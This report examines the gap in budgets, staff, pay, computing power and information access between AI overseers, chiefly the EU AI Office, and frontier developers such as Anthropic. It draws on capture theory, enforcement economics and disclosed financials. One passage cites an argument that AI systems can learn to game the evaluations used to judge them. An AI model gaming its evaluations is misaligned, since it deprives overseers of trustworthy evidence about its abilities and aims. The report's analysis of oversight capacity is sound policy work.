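# The resource gap between AI regulators and the companies they oversee

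## What the resource gap is and how it could weaken oversight

The resource gap is the difference in money, technical staff, pay, computing power and access to information between the public bodies that oversee AI and the companies they oversee. These companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The public bodies include the European Union's AI Office, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and a model-testing centre in the US Commerce Department. California and New York have also passed frontier AI laws. The overseers have much smaller budgets and fewer technical staff than the companies, and they offer lower salaries, which makes it harder to hire more.

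The gap matters because a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or report an accident means little if nobody outside the company can tell whether it complied. Researchers have catalogued these duties more thoroughly than the means of enforcing them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records which bodies exist and what their mandates are, but leaves to future work whether they have the staff, budget and technical skill to carry them out.

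A shortage of resources could weaken oversight in several ways. An industry might steer regulation towards its own interests (regulatory capture). A regulator might accept a company's own evaluation instead of checking independently (deference). Or enforcement might be weak, with few inspections, slow cases or penalties that are low relative to the violations. These problems arise in different ways, and more money would help with some more than others.

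### The five parts of the gap

Money is the part of the gap that is easiest to measure and to misread. An overseer's annual budget is usually compared with a developer's annual spending. But much of the developer's spending goes on data centres, which no overseer needs to match, and the overseer may spend much of its own budget on work unrelated to frontier models. A fairer figure would include only what the overseer spends on examining those models.

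Total headcount can also overstate a regulator's capacity to oversee AI companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU AI Office's staff work across six units, including one for "Excellence AI and Robotics" and one for "AI for Societal Good". Two other units enforce the rules on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A useful count therefore includes only the engineers and scientists who can evaluate a model and who work in the units that do so, and it gives the date of the count.

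A fair comparison of pay looks at what machine-learning researchers with the same experience would earn at a regulator and at an AI company, including company shares. The pay gap partly explains the staff shortage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States and a finding that uncompetitive pay stops agencies from recruiting and keeping specialists. Vacancy rates and the time an agency takes to fill a post show how much the pay gap hurts its hiring.

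Computing power here means the number of hours on advanced AI chips that an overseer can use for tests. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) observes that a government with substantial public computing capacity can support independent testing directly. An overseer without its own chips can rent them. It can also run its tests on the developer's machines, but the developer may then be able to watch the tests.

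Access to information has no natural unit, but it can be described by what an overseer may see, such as the finished model as customers use it, a version without safety filters, the developer's internal test results, and its records of accidents. It also matters how soon the overseer sees these, and whether it has a right to see them or depends on the developer's invitation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure can remove commercial secrecy but does nothing about the growing gap between what the systems can do and what overseers can understand. A regulator could receive every document it asked for and still lack the people to interpret them, so adding the five parts into a single score would hide the shortage that limits oversight.

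### Regulators and testing institutes

A regulator, such as the EU AI Office, has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Testing institutes, such as the British institute and the American centre, evaluate models but cannot compel or punish developers.

Testing institutes and regulators need different resources, so two bodies with a hundred employees each could face quite different shortages. A testing institute needs researchers who can devise new tests, chips to run them on, and the goodwill of developers, who can withdraw access. A regulator needs investigators, and lawyers who can defend a decision in court against a company with a far larger legal budget. It also needs enough technical staff to know which questions to ask and when to doubt the answers, but it can commission much of the testing from someone else.

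*Regulating AI Agents* compares the AI Office with METR, a private organisation that evaluates frontier models and concentrates on the risks of agents. METR employs 30 people for that work alone, which the paper treats as a sign of a stark disparity. The figure is a fair benchmark for a regulator's testing work but not for its whole staff, because METR does not draft guidance, handle complaints or impose fines.

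### Capture

The economic theory of capture goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. The state can coerce, and an industry may want to use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Voters seldom stop it, because taking part in a separate decision on every such matter would demand far too much of each of them.

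Stigler illustrated his theory with the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. He related the limits to the number of trucks on farms, the average length of railway hauls and the quality of the roads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so were less threatened by trucks. The three factors accounted for about half the variation among 48 states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is now widely associated with the idea.

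Stigler's theory of capture does not depend on the regulator being underfunded. An industry that wants protection from rivals is better served by an agency strong enough to provide it, so the theory gives little reason to expect that a bigger budget would prevent capture. A reply to Stigler in ProMarket, a University of Chicago online publication, disputes his premise, arguing that regulators' beliefs about a rule's consequences usually matter a great deal and that scholars should study what information regulators receive and find credible. Resources matter in that account because they affect what information a regulator can obtain and how well it can assess it.

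Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how the volume of information companies submit can weaken oversight. American law requires an agency to consider everything that interested parties submit on a proposed rule, with no limit on volume. Companies send letters, technical memoranda, formal comments, petitions and notices of appeal, and overstretched staff struggle to keep up. Public-interest groups run out of time and money and drop out, so the agency hears mostly from one side. Wagner's examples come from pollution and toxics rules. In Wagner's account, this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when companies have no plan to manipulate anyone.

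Pay and staffing also shape whom officials trust. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circles. In one experiment that Kwak cites, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in fact more or less at random, and other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. A lawyer who earns several times an official's salary may have a similar advantage. Kwak expects such cues to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to devote to it, as is the case with frontier AI. Regulators do not always come to favour industry, however. People often join an environmental agency because they want to protect the environment, and well-organised campaign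 groups meet them as regularly as industry does.

The difficulty is proof. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than they need, and that data on social ties between officials and lobbyists are hard to find. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too freely. They define it as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore:

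- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that companies had a motive to capture a regulator, or that they benefited, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made useful to the railways. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the commission was captured, but it contains only one interested man's prediction and is not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

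A promising case can fail even the first requirement. In the 1990s, during a customer's lawsuit against Citibank, a US banking regulator proposed a rule that freed national banks from other states' limits on late fees. Kwak is critical of the policy but grants that it might have lowered the cost of credit by sparing banks fifty different sets of rules.

By this standard, the flood of paper Wagner describes is capture only if companies intend it, and the same is true of cultural capture. The harm to the public may be just as great without intent, but the remedy differs. An agency that receives more submissions than it can handle needs people to read them and ways to filter them, whereas an industry that deliberately bends policy calls for limits on its influence. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules or enforcement weakened. From outside, an agency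 captured in this way can look exactly like one that has too few inspectors.

### Deference

Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. To repeat the test, an overseer needs access to the model, chips to run it on, and people who can design the questions and judge the answers. If it lacks any of these, it can still read the report and look for flaws in the method, but it has no results of its own to compare with the company's. If it rejects the finding, it will have to explain why.

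A hypothetical example shows what an overseer loses when it can't run its own tests. Suppose one new model in ten has the dangerous ability, and harmless models always pass the company's test. If the test misses one dangerous model in ten, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the test misses eight in ten, that chance is about 8%, only slightly below the 10% the overseer started with. The company's report could read the same in both cases. Only someone who can run other tests, at least on a sample of models, can find out how often the company's test misses dangerous ones.

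The resource gap can weaken oversight without lobbying or bad faith. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley on well-meaning agencies that depend on companies' information and lack the means to review it sceptically. Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a formal model of this problem. In the model, the firm holds the relevant knowledge, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. As policy grows more complex, outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers. The firm also invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims diverge from its own, because it fears that the agency will use that investment against it. A sceptical agency without independent expertise could therefore have less self-regulation to monitor and learn from.

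*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* casts doubt on whether more resources would end regulators' deference to companies. Arms inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios, but the paper argues that no redesign of regulation will supply an equivalent for what happens inside an AI system, whose track record comes largely from evaluations that it can learn to game. This objection is serious when the question is whether a model has hidden abilities or aims, but much weaker when it is whether a company ran the test it described or reported an accident on time, which competent staff with access to the records can settle.

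### Weak enforcement

The economics of enforcement starts from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, restates Becker's formula for the expected utility of an offence:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

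Here Y is the gain, f the fine, p the probability of detection and conviction, and U the value the offender puts on money. For a company that weighs a euro lost the same as a euro won, the formula reduces to Y − p × f. The fine deters the company when p × f is greater than Y, that is, when p is greater than the gain divided by the fine.

The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of turnover, so a hypothetical provider with a turnover of 30 billion euros could be fined up to 900 million. If it would gain 100 million euros by breaking a rule, the maximum fine deters it only when the chance of detection exceeds 100/900, or about 11%. Lower fines and slower cases raise that threshold.

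| Case | Gain (€ million) | Fine in today's money (€ million) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, paid at once | 100 | 900 | over 11% |
| A third of the maximum, paid at once | 100 | 300 | over 33% |
| Maximum fine, paid after five years (discounted at 10% a year) | 100 | 559 | over 18% |
| Maximum fine, paid at once, larger gain | 1,000 | 900 | no chance is high enough |

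Staffing affects the probability of detection, which *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats as depending on the public resources used to find violators and prove their liability. Suppose the regulator oversees fifteen such companies and picks which to investigate at random. If it has staff for one full investigation a year, each company faces a 7% chance of detection, and the violation is profitable. With staff for two, the chance rises to 13% and the violation is no longer profitable. If half of all investigations fail to prove a real breach, the regulator needs staff for four. A few extra investigators can therefore be enough to deter this offence, and hiring more beyond that point adds little deterrence.

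Higher fines can make up for a shortage of staff, up to a point. In Stigler's example, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $100. But the law may cap fines, and if a minor breach already draws the maximum, a company faces no greater fine for a major one. Stigler gives the example of a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so may as well take $5,000. According to Becker, people with experience of the courts generally think the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity.

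The condition covers only fines. A company may also fear lawsuits, bad publicity or an order to withdraw its product, and many companies obey rules they could profitably break. Where those pressures are strong, a regulator can secure compliance with a lower chance of detecting violations.

### Why equal resources are not the standard

No regulator matches the spending of the industry it oversees, and none needs to. Stigler defines the goal of enforcement as the degree of compliance that a society believes it can afford. Spending should rise until another euro would do as much good elsewhere. Owners of valuable property do much of their own guarding. Similarly, a developer can pay for the tests on its own models while the overseer checks a selection.

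Checking an AI model can cost less than building it. A developer has to pay for research, failed experiments and training, whereas an examiner starts with the finished model and can test a sample of its behaviour. METR evaluates frontier models with a staff of 30, which suggests that useful evaluation takes dozens of specialists rather than thousands. This cost advantage may shrink as models take on longer tasks that are harder to set and mark, and it disappears if the developer withholds the access that makes checking cheap.

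An overseer has enough money and computing power if it can do a particular job, such as repeating a key evaluation, reading a safety report critically, or carrying a case through to a decision. Its salaries, however, have to be judged against what developers offer, because both are trying to hire the same people. In court and in rulemaking, how much an overseer needs also depends on how much the company is willing to spend, because a company can win by wearing its opponent down.

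### Telling scarcity from political choice and weak law

An agency may fail to stop a violation because it lacks staff, because it lacks the legal power, or because its leaders do not want to act. Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve declined to examine nonbank mortgage lenders for breaches of consumer protection law, a decision Kwak finds hard to reconcile with a 1994 statute. The Fed funds itself from its own earnings, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain that decision.

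Weak law is the easiest of the rival explanations to test. If the agency had no right to see the evidence, or if the maximum fine was smaller than the company's gain, as in the last row of the table, no amount of hiring would have helped. Signs of political choice include powers that went unused while staff were available, money left unspent, and instructions to drop cases. If scarcity was the cause, there should be backlogs, refused requests for staff, and inspections that officials planned and then cancelled because they lacked staff. The agency should also have failed at the tasks for which it was short-handed and coped with the rest.

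Budgets are political, which blurs the line between scarcity and capture. A legislature may underfund an agency because it dislikes the agency's work. If companies lobbied for the cut to escape oversight, scarcity is the means of capture, and the evidence also has to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. One can still answer separately whether more staff would have changed the outcome.

The most convincing evidence on whether a lack of resources weakens oversight comes from staffing changes unrelated to how the companies behaved, such as a government-wide hiring freeze or the closure of one regional office. Suppose violations then rise among companies that lost their inspectors but stay level among similar companies that kept theirs. If both groups faced the same law and political leadership throughout, the shortage of inspectors is the most likely cause.

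## What frontier AI developers spend, employ and pay

Anthropic's finances are easier to examine than those of any other frontier developer, because the company had to disclose them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its prospectus, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later and added unaudited results for July to September. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, publish accounts for whole groups in which frontier AI is one activity among many, and most figures for OpenAI are outside estimates.

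### Spending

Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion of the third-quarter total, or about 57%. Staff cost $1.7 billion, about 10%, and a non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations added $2 billion.

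These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and more than that in the following three months. According to the Epoch AI analysis, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If an overseer's computing budget stayed flat, it would shrink by three-quarters in a year relative to Anthropic's.

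Some of the latest jump in spending reflects higher prices, so the dollar figures exaggerate how fast Anthropic's computing power grew. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of compute in the quarter on short-term contracts, which it describes as significantly more expensive than its multi-year ones.

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. This is the largest number in its prospectus, but the least suitable for comparison with a public budget because the commitments run for many years. About $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. That averages roughly $105 billion a year, which is still far above current spending. Fried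 (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that payments to Elon Musk's SpaceX for computing could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, but that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

Much of this computing power goes to serving customers rather than developing new models. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute for training and running models. Only the computing power used for research and development is relevant to comparisons of research capacity.

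### Staff and pay

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, five times as many as at the end of 2024. The cost of employing them averaged $106,920 a month each, as Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports from the amended prospectus. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese news item based on Business Insider's reporting, separates out share-based pay, which made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion. Dividing both parts by the headcount and multiplying by four gives a rough annual average:

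| Part of pay | Third quarter of 2026 | Annual average per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $1.1 billion | about $830,000 |
| Salary, bonus, benefits and payroll tax | $0.6 billion | about $450,000 |
| Total | $1.7 billion | about $1.28 million |

These are averages for the whole company, from senior researchers to office staff, and a few very large awards can pull an average well above what a typical employee receives. The $450,000 figure also includes benefits and the company's payroll taxes, so it is higher than the average salary. A government could create a special pay scale for AI specialists and perhaps match the cash part of this pay, but it has no shares to offer, and shares account for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's staff costs.

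The share offering made the difference look much larger. At the offer price of $83, employees' options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per worker, according to *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026). This figure is before tax and before the price employees pay to exercise their options. It is also wealth built up over years, so it should not be compared with an official's annual salary. Early employees hold a great deal of it, and at least 400 early hires stood to be worth $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). Someone who joined in the summer of 2026 received shares at a much later stage and has had less time to earn them.

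Kabir attributes total annual pay in the seven figures to competition for top AI specialists. Meta reportedly recruited one researcher with a far larger package, worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left in September 2026 after a year. A regulator trying to hire an experienced model evaluator is likely to face offers closer to seven figures than to the Meta package.

Sudden wealth could help public bodies a little, because a researcher with tens of millions of dollars can afford to take a government job that pays a tenth of their old salary. But they would probably have to sell their shares in their former employer or stay out of decisions about it, and an agency that relied on wealthy recruits would be choosing from a small and unusual group.

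### Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI

In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet and Meta reported research and development spending of $49.3 billion and $43.9 billion respectively. These figures overstate what the companies spend on frontier AI, because Alphabet's covers search, phones and self-driving cars as well as Google DeepMind, and Meta's includes social networks and headsets. Neither company separately reports the full cost of its frontier laboratory.

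Total headcount is a similarly misleading measure, because it makes Anthropic look much easier to oversee than Meta, when Anthropic's models may need just as much examination. Meta has about 67,000 employees, nearly thirteen times as many as Anthropic, yet investors valued the two companies at broadly similar amounts in November 2026. Anthropic's annual revenue per employee was $6.6 million, compared with an estimated $3.2 million at Meta and $2.5 million at Google.

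Estimates of computing power describe the laboratories more closely, but they are imprecise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Meta's figure is uncertain for the same reason.

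Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year in August. OpenAI's compute spending is of the same order as Anthropic's, which was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter.

### Safety, legal and lobbying staff

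An overseer deals mainly with the developer's staff who test models for dangerous abilities, write safety reports, answer legal demands and lobby, and rarely with those who sell its products or run its data centres. US accounting rules do not require companies to report the cost or headcount of the teams that deal with overseers, so this part of the comparison has the weakest data.

Voluntary disclosure may fill some of the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee the actions of AI agents. The three measures do not include a count of safety staff. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment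 teams. This would give outsiders better information without requiring them to match the company's spending, but the company would grant the access by choice, and the evaluators would not work for a regulator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that Anthropic is willing to host evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does.

An exact count of safety staff would still leave out the AI systems that work alongside them. Anthropic warned in the amended prospectus that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Fifty evaluators who can run large numbers of AI agents on the company's chips can do more testing than fifty officials who have to ration agents and chips. As AI takes over more of the work, headcount will become a worse measure of what companies and regulators can do,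 and access to models and computing power will matter more.

Lobbying is better documented, because US law requires companies to report federal lobbying spending every quarter. For 2024, Meta reported about $24.4 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. The forms list the subjects of the lobbying but not the amount spent on each, so it is impossible to tell how much of Meta's total went to lobbying on AI.

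The sums committed to elections are much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It opposes what it regards as excessive AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was about 28 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2024. The law requires political funds to name their donors but lets many non-profit groups keep theirs private, so official disclosures do not show the full total.

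None of this spending shows that an industry has captured a regulator. The two donations also support opposing aims, which complicates any claim that developers share one. Lobbying spending is better compared with what other interested groups spend than with an agency's budget, because Wagner's account of information capture depends on whether officials hear from more than one side.

### Which denominator to use

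An overseer's budget of $50 million a year for examining frontier models would look trivial or fairly substantial depending on which part of a developer's spending it is compared with. The table shows Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four. Two rows rest on assumptions that research uses between a third and two-thirds of compute, and that safety staff make up 5% of the workforce and cost the company's average per employee.

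| Denominator | Anthropic's annual rate | $50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All operating expenses | $70 billion | 0.07% |
| Compute for research (assumed share) | $13–27 billion | 0.2–0.4% |
| All staff | $6.8 billion | 0.7% |
| Safety staff (assumed share) | $340 million | 15% |

The overseer's share is about 200 times larger in the last row than in the first. The last row depends heavily on the assumed size of the safety team. The overseer's budget would equal 37% of the cost of safety staff if they made up 2% of the workforce, and 7% if they made up 10%. The row also omits the cost of the chips on which the team runs its tests. Adding 1% of Anthropic's compute, about $400 million a year, would more than double the cost of safety work and cut the overseer's share from 15% to 7%.

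An overseer with five developers of this size to examine would have $10 million for each, and every share in the table would fall to a fifth of its value. It could spread some costs across the developers, because a test designed for one company's model can often be used on the others.

A company's spending on safety work, including compute, is the fairest figure to compare with an overseer's resources when judging whether the overseer can check the company's evaluation, because both are doing similar work on the same model. Research spending is more relevant to whether the overseer can anticipate new abilities before a model arrives for testing. The gap in research spending is likely to remain enormous, so an overseer would do better to seek early information from developers than to try to reproduce their research.

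For hiring, the useful comparison is still between one person's pay at a regulator and at a company, with cash and shares counted separately. For litigation, the amount a company could spend matters more than its current legal bill. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, so a lack of money would not stop it from contesting a regulator's decision.

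A maximum fine based on last year's turnover can be too small to deter a fast-growing company, so the choice of year can matter as much as the choice of denominator. The EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.5 billion, on the projection that Epoch AI uses, so a fine imposed in late 2026 could not exceed roughly $135 million. That is less than the company took in per day in the third quarter of 2026, about $184 million. A year later the cap would be at least $1 billion, because it would be based on 2026 revenue, which reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months alone.

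## The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, would impose any fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models after an investigation by its AI Office. The Office opened in 2024 inside the Commission's department for digital policy. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that only the Office enforces the rules on these models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build on them.

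Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only ask companies to cooperate.

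### Powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to compel. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a series of steps that grow more severe:

- Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can take this step if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel of 60 outside experts warns of a systemic risk.
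- Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply with the Act or reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Office a very broad right to examine models. The Office can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed and order the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which removes one of the main drawbacks of running tests on a company's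 own machines. These rights allow an overseer to do a good deal of testing without owning many chips.

The same regulation offers some protection against the flood of submissions that Wagner describes in American agencies. A company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply, but it must keep to a length limit, and the Commission need not consider anything that arrives late. The length limit applies only at this stage. A company can still send long answers to earlier requests for information, and it can go to court afterwards.

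Outside experts could partly make up for the Office's shortage of evaluators. But before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts that the person or organisation has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers are the obvious customers for anyone who can test a frontier model, so this safeguard reduces a pool of candidates that Christoph already considers very small.

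In 2026 the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, expanded the Office's job. The Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems it enforces the bans on harmful practices and the new transparency rules, which require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and deepfakes to be labelled. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content took effect on 2 December.

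The Omnibus also postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This does little to relieve the staff who examine frontier models, because the rules on those models kept their original date. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that in November 2025 the Commission planned to hire another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for trying out new systems.

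### Staff

The Office has grown by about two-thirds since the end of 2024. It had around 85 staff then, and only about 30 of them worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Voss is a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act. The total had passed 125 by autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people.

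The two units that matter most for frontier AI are a compliance unit, which handles regulation, and a safety unit, which examines how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) quotes a reply from Virkkunen that put the safety unit's staff at "over 40", most of them with technical backgrounds. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the lower figure of 36 at the end of July.

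Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) puts the combined size of the two units at 71 in the summer of 2026. That would leave 35 people in the compliance unit on the lower figure for the safety unit, and 30 or fewer on the higher one, both of which are plausible. The figures for the safety unit may differ because a few people left between June and July, or because one count includes trainees and officials on loan from national governments. In September the New York Times reported that the safety unit had about 40 people. "About 40 in mid-2026" is therefore a fair summary, and a difference of five or six people has little bearing on whether the unit is large enough.

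*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) makes a more serious error by treating the 36 as the EU's entire enforcement staff, which leaves out the compliance unit and the national authorities. However, the national authorities were slow to take shape. Marcelin notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

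An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said at the end of July that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis puts the number at about 40 and says these are contract posts that the Commission expects to become available during 2027. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. The recruits will arrive too late to help with the first months of enforcement.

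### Budget, pay and hiring

Transformer, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, gives the Office's budget as €46.5 million (about $55 million) but does not state what period this covers. Anthropic's operating expenses reached that amount about every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026, although most of the spending was on computing power. The Office's budget also covers work on innovation and international affairs, so only part of it is available for examining frontier models.

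In 2025 the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. A year later, Anthropic's average cash cost per employee, excluding shares, was about $450,000, nearly four times the top of that range. The gap in take-home pay is somewhat smaller, because EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI.

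The Office cannot simply offer a sought-after candidate a higher salary. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, says rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from private companies. The UK's AI Security Institute can pay above normal civil service rates and has hired faster.

The AI Office faces other obstacles to hiring besides pay. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Staff must be citizens of an EU country, although much of the world's AI expertise is elsewhere. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says European specialists often move to the United States for the money or choose London or Paris over Brussels.

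Pressure to balance nationalities narrows the choice further. Baneth doubts that any formal rule requires this balance and describes the pressure as an implicit political wish for a range of perspectives. An informal preference is hard to challenge or measure, but it can slow an appointment when the best candidates for a specialist post come from the same two or three countries.

Senior appointments at the Office can take a long time. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced its choice, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, about 19 months later, at the end of July 2026. The Office's powers took effect three days after the announcement. The safety unit also still had no head in autumn 2025.

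Despite all this, the Office has attracted some strong candidates. Early members of the safety unit included a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, a recruit from Google and another from the British institute. But at least two people left the Office for the British institute in 2025.

A rough calculation suggests that recruitment limits the Office more than salary costs do. The Commission could afford many more specialists at its present rates if it could find them, since forty more at $120,000 each would cost only $4.8 million a year. But it could not afford to match the developers' pay, because paying all 71 people in the two units what Anthropic spends on an average employee would cost about $91 million, well above the Office's whole reported budget.

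### How many people the Office needs

Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units should have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. Most of them would work on the most advanced models, because the Office needs people who understand each kind of systemic risk, the market and the law, and who can keep up with the technology. Voss compared this with the British institute, which then had over 150 staff and no law to enforce, and with the team behind the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which Virkkunen had promised would reach 200.

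These comparisons show that governments can build teams of this size, but not that the AI Office needs one, because Voss did not estimate how many models the Office would have to examine, how often, or with how many people. Voss's argument about how the Commission used its staff is stronger. In December 2023 the Commission had promised 80 extra people for the AI Act, and Voss complained that the new staff were spread across the whole Office, including its work on international coordination.

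Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended a lower, later target of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. AI Founders reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in a 2026 open letter.

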